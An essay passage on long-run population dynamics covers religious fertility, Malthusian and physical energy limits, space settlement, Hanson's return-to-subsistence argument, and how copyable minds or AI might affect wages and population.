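In Galiani and Sosa's results for the United States, the population grows when they divide it by religion and shrinks when they divide it by race. A critique published in March 2026 objected that regrouping the same people shouldn't create or destroy growth, and traced the difference to the data and assumptions. For race, Galiani and Sosa used total fertility rates for 2023, when almost every group was below replacement. The highest rate among the large groups was about 1.95, for Hispanic Americans. For religion they used cohort fertility,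 which reflects earlier decades, when Americans had more children. On that measure Mormons had an average of 3.4 children and Muslims 2.4. They also assumed larger differences in fertility and retention between religions than between races.

Part of the difference could be legitimate, because the result depends on how the population is divided. If researchers grouped the 100 women by eye colour, each group would average about 1.6 children and the model would predict permanent decline. Grouping them by membership of the minority would show the 5% who will reverse that decline. In the same way, grouping people by race may hide differences in family size that grouping them by religion reveals. But the two divisions start from different average fertility, and they should at least agree on that because they cover the same population.

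Religious groups might also have fewer children now than their cohort fertility suggests. Muslims, at 2.4 children per woman, would need to keep more than 87% of their children in the faith to grow without converts, and any further fall in fertility would raise that figure. Mormons, at 3.4, would need 62%. A change in the population's make-up is therefore more plausible than a return to growth, because religious groups gain share if they grow faster or shrink more slowly than others, whereas a return to growth requires at least one of them to stay above the threshold.

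### What happens as a community grows

A small community can depend on outsiders for much of what it needs. As it grows, it needs more land, houses and jobs, and there are fewer outsiders to supply the rest. Whether it can dominate depends on whether its fertility and retention stay high as this happens.

The Amish have modernized in some ways while keeping their high fertility. Only about 37% of Pennsylvania Dutch speakers, nearly all of them Amish, lived on farms in the surveys used by *Amish fertility in the United States* (Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff, 2025), though many people associate large Amish families with farming. More than half had a telephone. Their fertility was still around six children per woman, about the same as for women born in the 1950s. Anderson adds that even fewer people seem to have left the community in recent years. When land near the old communities becomes expensive,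 families start new settlements. The Young Center counted 43 in the latest year.

Amish fertility also shows signs of strain. Stone and colleagues found no evidence of birth control among the most traditional households, which farmed and had no phone, but found modest signs of it in their wider samples. Fertility among Pennsylvania Dutch speakers rose in the late 2000s and then fell through 2020–21. Marginal Revolution's *How Long Until We're All Amish?* (2018) points out that Amish fertility moved similarly to that of other Americans, although Amish norms and use of contraception had barely changed. Amish farms and businesses have to make money, so an economic slump can affect even families who avoid television and smartphones.

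Official counts can also hide some losses, because the Young Center counts only groups that use horses and buggies. In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, new church factions have formed in recent years, some of them much more liberal. If one adopts cars, its members will drop out of the figures, and the remaining Amish will look as strict and fertile as before. But the strictest groups appear to have the most children, so the Amish could become stricter over time if those children also stay in their groups.

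The Haredim face greater economic difficulties because many of their men study religious texts full-time instead of working. 54% of Haredi men have jobs, compared with 81% of Haredi women, and 33% of Haredi families are poor. The number of full-time religious students rose by 83% between 2013 and 2023, which Cahaner and Malach attribute to increased state support. On average, Haredi households pay a third as much in income tax, social security and health insurance as other households.

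That arrangement becomes more expensive as the community grows. Israel now has nearly seven other residents for every Haredi, but it would have just over three if the Haredi share reached 23%. Tercatin's *By 2050, almost one in four Israelis will be ultra-Orthodox, study indicates* reports an Israel Democracy Institute estimate that the country's output could fall by 10% if Haredim do not integrate.

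Haredi families could become smaller if the state cuts its support or if Haredim move into better-paid work. Cuts would make large families harder to afford. Regev and Miletzky link the fall in Haredi fertility since 2003 partly to cuts in child allowances, along with housing costs and women's more demanding jobs. Better-paid work may lead Haredim to live more like other Israelis. Haredi women have 7.1 children in Modi'in Illit, a Haredi city, but 4.4 in Petah Tikva, where young Haredim are more integrated into work and education. Some of that gap may exist because couples who want fewer children choose to live in Petah Tikva.

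Fertility also differs between the main streams of Haredi society. It is 7.0 in the Hasidic stream, 6.6 in the Litvak stream, which emphasises religious study, and 5.3 among Sephardic Haredim, whose families came from North Africa and the Middle East. Sephardic fertility was 6.9 in 2003, which shows that fertility can fall by almost a quarter in 20 years even within a strict religious community.

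Israel's official projection gives 6.4 million Haredim in 2065, or 32% of the population. Regev and Miletzky expect 5.1 million if fertility stays at 6.2 children per woman and 3.8 million if it averages 5. Even at 5, the community would almost triple in 40 years. Haredi fertility fell from 7.3 to 6.2 over 17 years, then stopped falling in 2020. If the decline resumed at the same pace, fertility would take almost 60 more years to reach 2.4, the level at which a group that keeps 86.5% of its children no longer grows in the long run.

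A community that came to dominate the world would also have to do without outsiders. The Amish have a life expectancy of 81, but they use hospitals and medicines that other people provide, and few of them study beyond the age of about 14. If billions of people were Amish, some would have to become surgeons, chemists and engineers, which takes the long education that usually goes with later marriage and smaller families. Otherwise, the community would have to accept higher death rates.

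A high-fertility community could have far fewer children and still grow. If Amish women had three children instead of six and 85% of those children stayed Amish, the population would double about every 107 years. Starting from 421,200, it would pass 8 billion in roughly 1,500 years, unless it ran short of resources first.

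## How fast must resources grow to stay clear of Malthusian limits?

A population can grow for centuries without getting poorer if its technology and resources grow fast enough to keep up. The earlier formula for income per head, y = A(L/P)^a, shows how fast that is. (A is technology, L is land or natural resources in general, P is population and a is land's share of output.)

If g is the yearly growth rate of each quantity, then

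g_y = g_A + a × g_L − a × g_P

so income per head holds steady when

g_A + a × g_L = a × g_P

Suppose land's share of output is 0.3, the amount of land is fixed and population grows by 1% a year. Output also has to grow by 1% a year for everyone to stay as well off. The extra workers supply 0.7 percentage points of that, and better technology has to supply the other 0.3.

The table gives the yearly improvement in technology that keeps income steady on a fixed amount of land.

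| Population growth | Land's share 0.05 | Land's share 0.3 | Land's share 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37% (UN projection to the mid-2080s) | 0.02% | 0.11% | 0.37% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.30% | 1.00% |
| 2.3% (the world in 1963) | 0.12% | 0.69% | 2.30% |
| 3.45% (Haredim in Israel) | 0.17% | 1.04% | 3.45% |

A land share of 0.3 suits a farming society, and 0.05 is closer to a modern economy. A share of 1 means nothing can replace land, so technology must improve as fast as the population grows. The formula treats the share as constant, but it will rise if land becomes harder to replace as it gets scarcer.

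Between AD 1 and 1800 the world's population grew by less than 0.1% a year, and technological progress of 0.03% a year would have been enough to keep incomes steady. In rich countries productivity has grown by very roughly 1% a year over the past century. With a land share of 0.3, that rate could support population growth of more than 3% a year, which helps explain why incomes and population rose together for so long.

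### From 8.3 to 10.3 billion

If the world grows from 8.3 billion people to the UN's projected peak of 10.3 billion by the mid-2080s, output has to rise by 24% to keep consumption per head constant. Over 58 years that is 0.37% a year.

Food output has been growing much faster. Farmers harvested 9.4 billion tonnes of crops in 2019, according to UN Food and Agriculture Organization data cited in MAHB's *Population Size Revisited* (2022). That was about 53% more than in 2000, or growth of 2.2% a year, while the population grew by 1.2% a year. Tonnage is a crude measure, because a fifth of the 2019 harvest was sugar cane, which is mostly water, and about 40% of American maize becomes ethanol. Cereal yields, a better guide, rose from about 3.1 tonnes per hectare in 2000 to 4.1 in 2020, or 1.4% a year, nearly four times the rate that population growth alone requires.

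Rising incomes take up much of this margin, because people eat more animal products as they get richer. In the earlier grain calculation, someone who gets a fifth of their calories from grain-fed animals uses 2.2 times as much grain as someone who eats only grain. Someone who gets a third, which is about the share western Europeans get from animal products, uses 3 times as much. If everyone moved from a fifth to a third by the mid-2080s, grain use per head would rise by 36%. With population growth, the world would need 69% more grain, or 0.9% more each year.

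Cereal yields have risen almost linearly since 1961, by about 47 kilograms per hectare each year. If that continues, they will be about 65% higher by the mid-2080s, so the margin would be gone. This is a severe test, because cattle and sheep also eat grass, and most population growth will be in Africa, where yields are under 2 tonnes per hectare and have a lot of room to rise. Climate change could make the test harder to meet.

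Malthus also assumed that food production grows linearly. Goff points out in *Limits to Growth* that Malthus's argument doesn't need this assumption, since any growth slower than exponential will eventually fall behind an exponentially growing population. If yields keep gaining 47 kilograms a year, their growth rate will drop below 0.37% in about 180 years, when they reach nearly 13 tonnes. That matters only if the population is still growing by then, which the UN does not expect.

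Resources can also shrink. If oil's share of output is 0.05 and the amount available falls by 2% a year, technology has to improve by an extra 0.1% a year to compensate. But people have been bad at predicting when resources will shrink. Goff recounts that the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth* estimated the lifetimes of many minerals and fuels in three ways, and by all three the world should have run out of oil and natural gas by 2024. American oil output peaked at 9.6 million barrels a day in 1970 and fell to 5.0 million by 2008, as one geologist had more or less predicted. Then drillers learned to get oil out of shale, and by 2023 output was 12.9 million. These failed predictions are good evidence against treating known reserves as the total, but they don't show that the total is unlimited.

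### Sunlight and waste heat

As ACOUP points out, history covers only a finite stretch of time, so it matters whether the limits are 100 or 10,000 years away.

The formula for income per head can't settle this. A population that grows by 1% a year for 900 years becomes about 7,800 times larger, and with a land share of 0.3, technology only has to become 15 times better to keep everyone as well off. By then there would be 64 trillion people, each using 7,800 times less land than today. The formula allows this because it lets people replace land with labour and knowledge indefinitely. But every person needs some energy, so there is a physical minimum to the resources each person can live on.

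Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts), or 2,400 watts per person. The table shows how long energy use could grow before it equalled various larger supplies.

| Supply | Power in watts | Years at 0.1% growth | Years at 1% | Years at 2.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight that reaches the Earth | 1.7 × 10^17 | 9,100 | 910 | 400 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.9 × 10^26 | 30,600 | 3,070 | 1,350 |
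| All the stars in the Milky Way | 4 × 10^37 | 56,000 | 5,620 | 2,460 |

The last column uses the growth rate from *Galactic-Scale Energy*, a 2011 post on the physicist Tom Murphy's blog, Do the Math. He chose 2.3% a year because it multiplies energy use by ten every century. American energy use has grown faster, at 2.9% a year since 1650. He started from 12 terawatts and got almost the same dates, because a starting point nearly twice as high shifts them by only about 20 years. He called his own assumptions "deeply flawed" and said that was the point, since anyone who expects the growth to continue has to defend them.

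A calculation for food gives a similar result. Jones, in *Future Exponential Economic Growth in Space*, calculated that a person needs 121 watts of food energy, and that people now eat about one ten-thousandth of the solar energy that falls on crops. The rest is lost to inefficient photosynthesis, inedible stalks, livestock, transport and processing. At that efficiency, all the sunlight that reaches the Earth would feed 143 billion people. At 10% efficiency, which Jones treats as the theoretical maximum, it would feed 143 trillion. Starting from 7 billion people and growing by 1.1% a year, the population would reach the first limit in 274 years and the second in 905.

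The Earth would become too hot before then. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, even if it comes from a nuclear reactor that emits no carbon dioxide. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, modelled the warming with a balance between incoming and outgoing energy. If Q is the waste heat per square metre, S is the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre) and α is the share that the Earth reflects (about 0.3), the temperature T rises from its starting value T₀ by

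ΔT/T₀ = [1 + 4Q / ((1 − α)S)]^(1/4) − 1

Waste heat now averages about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 watts trapped by greenhouse gases, and warms the planet by about 0.01°C. But if energy use grows by 1% a year from its present level, waste heat alone adds 6°C after about 630 years. Balbi and Lingam use 6°C as a threshold because such rapid warming might cause a global collapse of biodiversity. After about 840 years the warming reaches 42°C, and the planet may start losing its water to space.

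The model leaves out clouds, ice and changes in the atmosphere, but such details would not change the dates much. If people cut the waste heat from each unit of energy by a factor of ten, the thresholds would arrive about 230 years later.

Solar panels help more, because they use sunlight that would mostly have warmed the ground anyway. They add heat only by absorbing light that the Earth would otherwise have reflected, which for perfect panels is 30% of the power they collect. Covering the whole planet with perfect panels would still warm it by about 27°C.

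In 1964 the British physicist John Fremlin calculated a less strict heat limit, Time reported. He started with 3 billion people doubling every 37 years. They would first give up meat and wildlife, then farm plankton, then put mirrors in orbit to warm the poles, and later make food from waste and human corpses. After a little under 900 years, there would be 60 million billion people, or 120 per square metre, in air-conditioned buildings 2,000 storeys high, and the Earth's outer surface would glow orange-red.

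Fremlin was at least half joking. At 121 watts each, that many people would give off about 40 times as much heat as the Earth receives from the Sun, so feeding them would require a source of energy other than sunlight. The limit is useful mainly because it is so generous. It allows more than seven million people for each person alive today, yet a population growing at 1.9% a year would still reach it in less than 1,000 years.

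### Why space settlement doesn't remove the limit

The Sun emits about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and people living in orbit around the Sun would not heat the Earth. Jones argues that expansion into the galaxy would allow exponential growth to continue.

The growth would have to happen in space. Keeping Earth's population constant through emigration today would require ships to carry away about 190,000 people every day. Settlers could instead have their children elsewhere, but they would still have to reach new stars quickly enough without travelling faster than light.

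After t years, settlers who left the Earth in every direction at a constant speed v have reached a sphere with the volume

V = (4/3)π(vt)³

The sphere's volume grows as the cube of time, so its yearly growth rate is 3/t. That rate falls below 1% after 300 years, below 0.1% after 3,000 and below 0.01% after 30,000. Faster ships make the sphere larger but don't change how quickly its growth slows. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, conclude from the same reasoning that in the long run the economy can grow no faster than a power of time, such as t³, so its growth cannot stay exponential.

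Even so, 1% growth could continue after 300 years, because settlers would by then have far more stars within reach than they could use. The population could keep growing by 1% a year until it had filled the region within reach. For a rough estimate of how long that would take, suppose the Milky Way's stars are spread evenly over a flat disc 100,000 light years across, with the Earth well inside it. Settlers travelling at the speed of light would reach about 1% of the stars in 5,200 years, and energy use growing by 1% a year would equal the output of the stars they had reached at about the same time. With ships a tenth as fast, energy use would catch up with the output of the stars reached after about 4,700 years.

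After that, population could not outgrow resources for long unless each person used less. The number of stars within reach in a flat disc grows as the square of time, so after 5,200 years it would be rising by only 0.04% a year. Space settlement therefore delays the energy limit by several thousand years and then allows slower growth than in most farming societies.

Even this slow growth would eventually end if the universe keeps expanding ever faster, as most cosmologists expect. Distant galaxies are moving away so quickly that light leaving the Earth today will never reach them. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calls the part that people could still influence the "affectable universe". It extends 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies. About three galaxies slip out of reach each year, and in roughly 150 billion years only the 55 or so in our own group will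 still be within reach.

The affectable universe gives off about a billion times as much starlight as the Milky Way, which is enough for another 2,100 years of growth at 1%. Its total energy is far greater than its starlight but still finite, and ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth of its matter.

Ord warns that these limits would not apply if dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, behaves differently than in the standard model. One commenter in *The Upper Limit of Value*, a forum discussion of Sandberg and Manheim's paper, thinks there is a more than 0.1% chance that physicists are wrong about the universe being finite for human purposes. If the expansion stopped accelerating, settlers might keep reaching new galaxies forever. But the number they reached could grow no faster than t³, so exponential growth would still fail.

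### Can value grow without matter?

Income can rise without more energy use, although the calculation so far has assumed that more people or more income requires more energy. For example, a better novel uses no more paper than a worse one. The Expected Optimism blog post *The Undiscovered Country and the Final Frontier* (2012) argues in reply to Murphy that output and well-being could keep growing even if energy use stopped rising.

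In *Limits To Growth*, a 2009 post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson tried to show that economic growth can't go on forever. He started with ten billion people whose average income is 20 times subsistence, in an economy that doubles every 15 years. After 10,000 years, that economy would be 10^200 times larger. There are about 10^70 atoms within a million light years, so each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living, or one person living 10^140 times better.

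That many people presumably could not fit into an atom, so the question is whether one person could live that well. Hanson tests this with a bet. Someone at subsistence can either move up to today's average income, about 20 times subsistence, or roll 69 ten-sided dice and get 10^140 times subsistence only if every die shows a one. Suppose satisfaction rises with the square root of income, a common assumption in economics. The certain option then gives a satisfaction of √20, or about 4.5, while the bet gives an expected satisfaction of 10^−69 × √(10^140), or 10, so the bet is the better choice. Hanson thinks no experience could be good enough to justify odds like that, and therefore that no human being could have such an income in any meaningful sense.

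Bryan Caplan, also an economist, answered that economics is about value, not matter. On Econlib in 2009, he asked why the economy couldn't keep growing in virtual reality, where everyone could rule a simulated utopia. In a follow-up there, he imagined a universe with one person and a machine in which anything that person thinks of happens, and asked why that person's standard of living isn't infinitely higher than ours. Hanson asked in reply whether anyone would give up half their income for an arbitrarily small chance of using the machine.

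That reply is strong if income measures how much people care about what they get, but weaker if income is only a statistic. If satisfaction levels off at high incomes, a rich person could refuse Hanson's bet even while falling prices for simulated pleasures led economists to keep recording 2% growth. Karnofsky, in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, avoids this problem by counting only real growth, in which people get 2% more each year of whatever they value about the economy.

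Karnofsky imagines a life in which each second is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. An economy growing by 2% a year would take about 9,000 years to provide the equivalent of one year of such life for every atom in the galaxy. (He counts ten times too many seconds in a year, but correcting this brings the date forward by only 116 years.) After another 1,200 years, each atom's year would have to be worth 20 billion times as much. He accepts that this is possible in theory, but argues that the only reason to expect it is a trend a couple of centuries old. He thinks it more likely that people would learn how to arrange matter well and then quickly approach a limit.

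Sandberg and Manheim calculate how little annual growth even enormous wealth would allow. They imagine converting all the Milky Way's mass into human beings, ignoring their need for food and air, and having each produce $1 million a year for 100,000 years. Compared with the present value of everything humanity produces now, that is an annual return of 0.08%. If each person produced 10^100 dollars a year, the return would still be only 0.3%.

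Unenumerated's *Staving off cosmic Malthus* (2009) questions the use of atom counts as a limit and looks for more "room at the bottom", or ways to pack more minds or information into the same space. This is a fair criticism of the 10^70 figure, since nobody knows how many minds matter could support. But Hanson's conclusion hardly depends on the exact figure. An economy that doubles every 15 years would reach a limit a billion times higher only about 450 years later.

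### What efficiency buys

The debate about value matters less for population than it seems, because a very good virtual world can make people happier without reducing how much food they need. In a later Econlib post, Caplan agreed with Hanson about flesh-and-blood lives, as opposed to simulations. He even expected entertainment to become cheaper compared with children, so that people near a Malthusian limit could have wonderful art and games but barely afford to raise two children.

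People can still delay a limit by using less energy each. If the amount needed per person falls by a factor of k and stays there, a population growing at a rate g per year reaches the limit ln k / ln(1 + g) years later.

| Change | Factor | Extra years of growth at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Cut waste heat to a tenth | 10 | 230 |
| Use only the 121 watts a person needs as food, instead of 2,400 | 20 | 300 |
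| Raise the share of sunlight that becomes food from 0.01% to 10% | 1,000 | 690 |
| Run computers at the coldest temperature the universe will reach | 3 × 10^30 | 7,000 |

The last row concerns minds that run on computers. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy proportional to the temperature. Space is now at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero and cools as the universe expands. According to Ord, it will stop cooling at about 10^−30 degrees in 1.4 trillion years, and a civilisation that waited until then could in principle do vastly more computing with the same energy. He treats this as an upper bound, because it may be impossible to build a computer that works at that temperature. Even then, according to *Universal Limits on Computation*, the accelerating expansion of the universe caps the total information that any civilisation can ever process. *Life, The Universe,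 and Nothing* concludes that conscious life made of matter is unlikely to last forever in any kind of universe.

Slower growth delays these limits much longer than greater efficiency does. At 0.1% growth instead of 1%, every limit in the energy table takes ten times as long to reach, and a population that stops growing never reaches any of them. None of these limits is close. According to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of whether AI could make the economy grow many times faster than it does now, fundamental physical limits are too far away to prevent even growth that fast this century. Caplan adds that the claim that growth "has to stop sometime" was just as true when there were 10,000 people.

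## Is a return to subsistence the long-run default?

A population that stops growing never reaches the limits set by sunlight or heat. Robin Hanson, the economist who counted the atoms in the galaxy, thinks that humanity's descendants won't stop for good, and that most of them will live near subsistence. He set out this view in *This is the Dream Time*, a 2009 essay on Overcoming Bias, and in *Future Fertility*, another Overcoming Bias post from the same month. His argument has three premises:

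- Resources will eventually grow more slowly than populations can.
- Some lineages will have more surviving children than others, and will pass on the inclination to have them through genes or upbringing.
- Nothing will hold down births everywhere.

If all three are true, the fast-growing lineages come to make up most of the population, and output can't grow as fast as they do. Income per head falls until parents can afford only enough children to replace themselves.

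The premise about resources is the safest, because the speed of light limits how fast settlers can reach new resources. Resource growth must therefore eventually fall far below 0.7% a year, the rate at which a population doubles every century.

Once output stopped growing, incomes could fall quickly by historical standards. In 2009 Hanson put the world's average income at about 20 times subsistence and the median, in a passage that Econlib quotes, at about five times. If the population doubled every century while total output stayed the same, the average would reach subsistence in about 430 years and the median in about 230. If extra workers added to output as in the earlier formula, with land's share at 0.3, those declines would take 1,440 and 770 years, respectively. These longer estimates are too optimistic, because the population would reach about 180 trillion by the end, and land's share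 would rise long before then.

### Will some lineages keep growing?

A group can double every century if women average 2.6 children and all of them stay in the group, or three children if 86% stay. Amish and Haredi fertility is far higher than this. Hanson's examples were the Hutterites, the Hmong and the Mormons, but Hutterite families are much smaller than they were a century ago.

Hanson admitted that any one group might break up or assimilate. He claimed only that, over a thousand to a million years, selection would favour whichever groups kept their fertility high. This claim is safer than a forecast about the Amish in particular. But the argument is strongest if groups rise and fall independently, and fertility has fallen in nearly all of them as schooling and contraception spread. If the same influences reach every group, having many groups does less than it seems to ensure that some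 keep their fertility high.

He also asked whether anyone doubts that selection for the largest sustainable population kept people near subsistence until about 1800. There are good reasons to doubt it. Malthus's mechanism works without selection, even if everyone has the same habits, as long as higher incomes lead to more surviving children. English couples married late and many people never married, which would be odd if selection had been maximising their numbers. English farm wages were also well above what a labourer needed to stay fit for work.

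Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives a better reason to expect selection to become stronger. It argues that when technology changes quickly, habits that suit one period don't have time to spread before the next begins. If technology eventually stops changing, selection will have time to work. This would link two of Hanson's premises, because whatever ended growth in output would probably also end the supply of inventions, such as the pill, that keep disrupting family life. But religions and fashions can change without new technology, so new low-fertility lifestyles might still appear.

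Hanson has since changed his mind about how a return to subsistence would happen. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he expects an economic decline and a pause in innovation that begin in about 40 years and last several centuries. World population would fall, then rise again as insular, fertile groups such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews grew. In *Dreamtime Drift*, a 2024 post on the same blog, he admits that he hadn't thought much about how painful a return to stronger selection might be.

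Hanson's argument is compatible with Geruso and Spears's view that persistently low fertility is likely. They studied the countries where fertility is already low, while Hanson's argument is about whoever is left after fertility has been low for a long time. It depends on someone being left, which would not happen if every group's fertility stayed below replacement for long enough.

### How poor is subsistence?

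The income at which couples raise just two surviving children depends on what they want as well as what they need. Suppose couples in one lineage have two surviving children at ten times the bare minimum income for survival, and couples in another do so at five times. Both lineages grow while income is above ten times the minimum. Between ten and five, the more demanding lineage shrinks, but the other keeps growing and income continues to fall until it reaches five.

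Subsistence could therefore be comfortable at first and become less so whenever a lineage appeared that accepted a lower standard of living, with the bare minimum for survival as the only floor. Incomes would approach that floor faster if parents passed on their standards more reliably, but surveys in rich countries have found only a weak link between the family sizes of parents and children.

Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2009) that "subsistence" was a misleading word, because he expected children to become expensive compared with entertainment, so anyone who gave up a child could live very well. For example, a couple who spent 60% of their income on two children would have 75% more to spend on themselves if they had only one. Caplan concluded that people in Hanson's future would be working to feed their children by choice, because they would care about children much more than people do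 now.

Whether people at subsistence could keep their pleasures depends on what those pleasures cost. A lineage that gives up something expensive can put the savings into a third child, and will outgrow lineages that don't. Giving up a virtual world that costs almost nothing saves almost nothing, so selection would do little to remove it. But even free entertainment takes time that people could spend working or looking after children.

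The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more worried than Caplan. In a 2004 essay on the future of human evolution, he argued that competition could gradually eliminate what people care about even while intelligent life flourished. Play, art and conversation might survive only as far as they helped someone compete. At the extreme, minds might lose conscious experience because it was no use to them.

Assadi gives a historical example of competition making life worse. Farmers got more food from each acre than hunter-gatherers did, so they were more numerous and tended to win fights over land. Farming spread across most of the world, although early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease. Hardly anyone would have chosen this outcome, but it didn't depend on anyone choosing it. But Assadi also points out that the world contains many good things even though it is largely a product of evolution.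 Selection and human values can therefore overlap, though there is no reason to expect them to match.

### Limits on births

Hanson qualified his prediction with "unless strong central controls prevent it". Bostrom thought that under some conditions a globally coordinated policy would be the only remedy. Such a policy would have to be widespread but might not have to be permanent.

Suppose the population doubles every century when people are free to have as many children as they like. With 1.5 children per woman, it would halve in about 62 years. Limiting fertility to 1.5 children per woman for a little under two-fifths of the time would keep the population roughly level, with no limits the rest of the time.

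Gaps in coverage matter more. If a limit applied to everyone except a community of 1,000 people, and that community doubled every century, it would number 8 billion in about 2,300 years. But it would have only about a million members after 1,000 years, leaving plenty of time to notice it and extend the limit. Enforcement would become much harder if people settled other stars, because a distant colony might be too large or too far away to control by the time a government learned it was growing.

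No government has ever ruled the whole world, but according to Assadi, states might solve the problem without one by coordinating closely. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey agreed to limit licences and rotate fishing spots, and policed the system themselves. Countries also cooperated to stop using the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Births are a harder case, because many people think governments have no right to decide how many children anyone has. Governments have lowered births, as China did in the 1970s, but each acted within its own borders and for its own reasons.

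National self-interest might help prevent a return to subsistence. A reader of Hanson's essay thought that rulers would restrict births wherever growth caused them problems. If national power came to depend more on machines than on soldiers and workers, countries that spent too much on raising people would fall behind their rivals, and competition would favour small populations. But competition could also favour large populations, since for most of history larger populations have won wars.

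Population control would be hard to sustain indefinitely. Assadi notes that even a world government that lasted a million years would rule for only a tiny fraction of the time the Earth will remain habitable. He thinks artificial intelligence might make rules last longer, because systems that never age could keep enforcing them after the people who wrote them had died.

Assadi also shows how confident someone would have to be to dismiss the problem. He identifies three things that could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong cooperation between states, or defences so good that each society could ignore its rivals. If each has a 50% chance of existing when the others don't, there is a 12.5% chance that none of them will. For that chance to fall below 1%, each would need a probability of about 79%. Assuming that humanity survives, these calculations give the minimum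 chance that competition decides the future, because a world government could exist and still fail to act. But they cover every kind of future that almost nobody would choose, not only those with low incomes.

### Can property protect the less fertile?

Families could also protect themselves from falling wages. Caplan, citing the economist Steven Landsburg, suggested on Econlib that people who worry about this should have fewer children and put the money they save into a trust that owns land and other assets whose value rises with population. Suppose two women start with equal estates, and each woman in the first family has one surviving daughter while each woman in the second has two. After ten generations, the first estate has one heiress and the second has 1,024, each with about a thousandth as much as the first heiress.

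Caplan accepted that the smaller family would be increasingly outnumbered, but it would not die out. His readers raised three objections. One reader expected the majority to judge such inequality unfair and redistribute the wealth. Another pointed out that the heirs would marry into larger families. A third noted that finite space can't support exponential population growth forever. In a population of constant size, a family whose share keeps falling must shrink. But once space ran out, the other families would also have only two surviving children, so a family rich enough to afford two could keep its share.

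Whole nations could do the same by limiting births and keeping control of their land. The table shows what would happen if output depended only on land, if nations that limited births lived at 20 times subsistence, and if the populations of all other nations grew until their incomes fell to subsistence.

| Share of land held by nations that limit births | Share of people who live in them | Average income (multiple of subsistence) | Median income (multiple of subsistence) |
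|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 1.9 | 1 |
| 90% | 31% | 6.9 | 1 |
| 95% | 49% | 10.3 | 1 |
| 99% | 83% | 16.8 | 20 |

Secure property would let some people stay rich indefinitely, even if nobody else limited births. But Hanson's prediction is about most of humanity's descendants, and the median person would still live at subsistence unless nations that limited births owned more than 95% of the land. The other nations would be so crowded that a small share of the land would hold most of the people.

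The owners also need to be able to defend what they have. Assadi's example is the Andaman islanders in the Indian Ocean, who kept hunting and gathering partly because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Today nuclear weapons allow North Korea to resist much richer countries. In the very distant future, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies, so none could invade another. But a nation safe from invasion can still have fast-growing families, so it would also need limits on births, or property rights that stopped those families from living off everyone else's land.

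### Ideas that compete with children

The steady supply of new low-fertility lifestyles that Kolk and his colleagues modelled could stop population growth without winning over everyone. A lineage that would otherwise double every century stops growing if about 19% of each generation's children adopt a childless way of life. That share can vary between generations, as long as it is high enough on average.

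Unenumerated suggests that culture might keep outpacing genes, but also gives the rebuttal that ideas compete too. A belief can spread because strangers find it persuasive, but also because it encourages believers to have many children and raise them in the faith.

The lineages that remain after each new fertility-lowering idea are the ones that resisted it, so later ideas may influence them less. A steady supply of new ideas could still keep fertility low if resistance to one gave little protection against the next. A community that resists television may still have fewer children because of high land prices or the wish for a better-paid job. Fertility can fall at different times in different lineages, but it has to fall in every large lineage before that lineage grows to dominate the rest.

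### Recurrent disasters

Wars, epidemics and natural disasters could also keep the population down. To offset a doubling every century, they would have to kill half of all people once a century, or cause an equivalent number of deaths spread over the years. At today's population, that would be about 58 million extra deaths a year, nearly as many as now occur from all causes. If the population grew by only 0.1% a year, one disaster that killed half of all people every 700 years would be enough.

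The survivors would be better off, as English workers were after the Black Death, but only because frequent deaths raise the subsistence income. Disasters would also have to strike the places where people were multiplying, and a single disaster would be unlikely to halve a population spread among many stars.

### Minds that can be copied

Human reproduction is slow, which gives people centuries to respond to rapid growth. They might lose that time if engineers learned to run minds as software. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined "uploads", working computer models of individual human brains. Copying one could take minutes, so population would depend on how quickly factories could build computers and how much the computers cost to run. Hanson told Gizmodo that competition would push wages down to roughly the cost of the hardware plus a share of the cost of training. If the hardware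 cost $5,000 a year and training came to $1,000 a year per copy, a job that now pays $50,000 would pay a little over $6,000. Kremer's explanation for rising incomes, that women can have only so many children, would no longer apply. Hanson expected total wealth to rise even as wages fell, and thought selection would leave most uploads valuing life even when it was hard or short.

On Econlib, Caplan called the Malthusian model a colossal failure for biological humans over the past few centuries, but agreed that it would suit minds that can be copied. His 2011 slogan there was "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after Julian Simon, who thought that more people meant more ideas. Robots would have to live on their wages, while humans could live on what they owned. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* similarly argues that if AI could do every human job, human wages might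 fall below what a person needs to survive. Owners of land, energy and computers could still be rich, and everyone else would depend on them or on the state. The owners' wealth would also depend on property rights surviving while copies came to outnumber humans within years instead of generations.

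## Would a population cut by catastrophe grow back?

Suppose the world has 10 billion people and a pandemic kills half of them. The number of people alive 100 or 300 years later depends mostly on what controls births. The table compares five assumptions from earlier sections.

| What controls births | 100 years later | 300 years later | 300 years later without the pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowding, on a logistic curve with K of 10 billion and a maximum growth rate of 1% | 7.3 | 9.5 | 10 |
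| Crowding, but each death also lowers K by 0.9 (Cohen's moving ceiling) | 5.2 | 5.7 | 10 |
| Habit: women have 2.1 children whatever the population | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Habit: women have 1.5 children whatever the population | 1.6 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Habit: 95% of women have 1.5 children and 5% have three, like their mothers, until numbers reach a limit of 10 billion | 2.4 | 9.0 | 10 |

(Figures are in billions and leave out momentum.)

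If population follows a logistic curve, it eventually recovers from the pandemic. The total loss is 693 billion years of human life, the equivalent of 10 billion people living for 69 years. If women always average 2.1 children instead, the population stays 5 billion smaller for as long as humanity lasts. After 10,000 years, the loss is 50 trillion years of life, 72 times the loss on the logistic curve.

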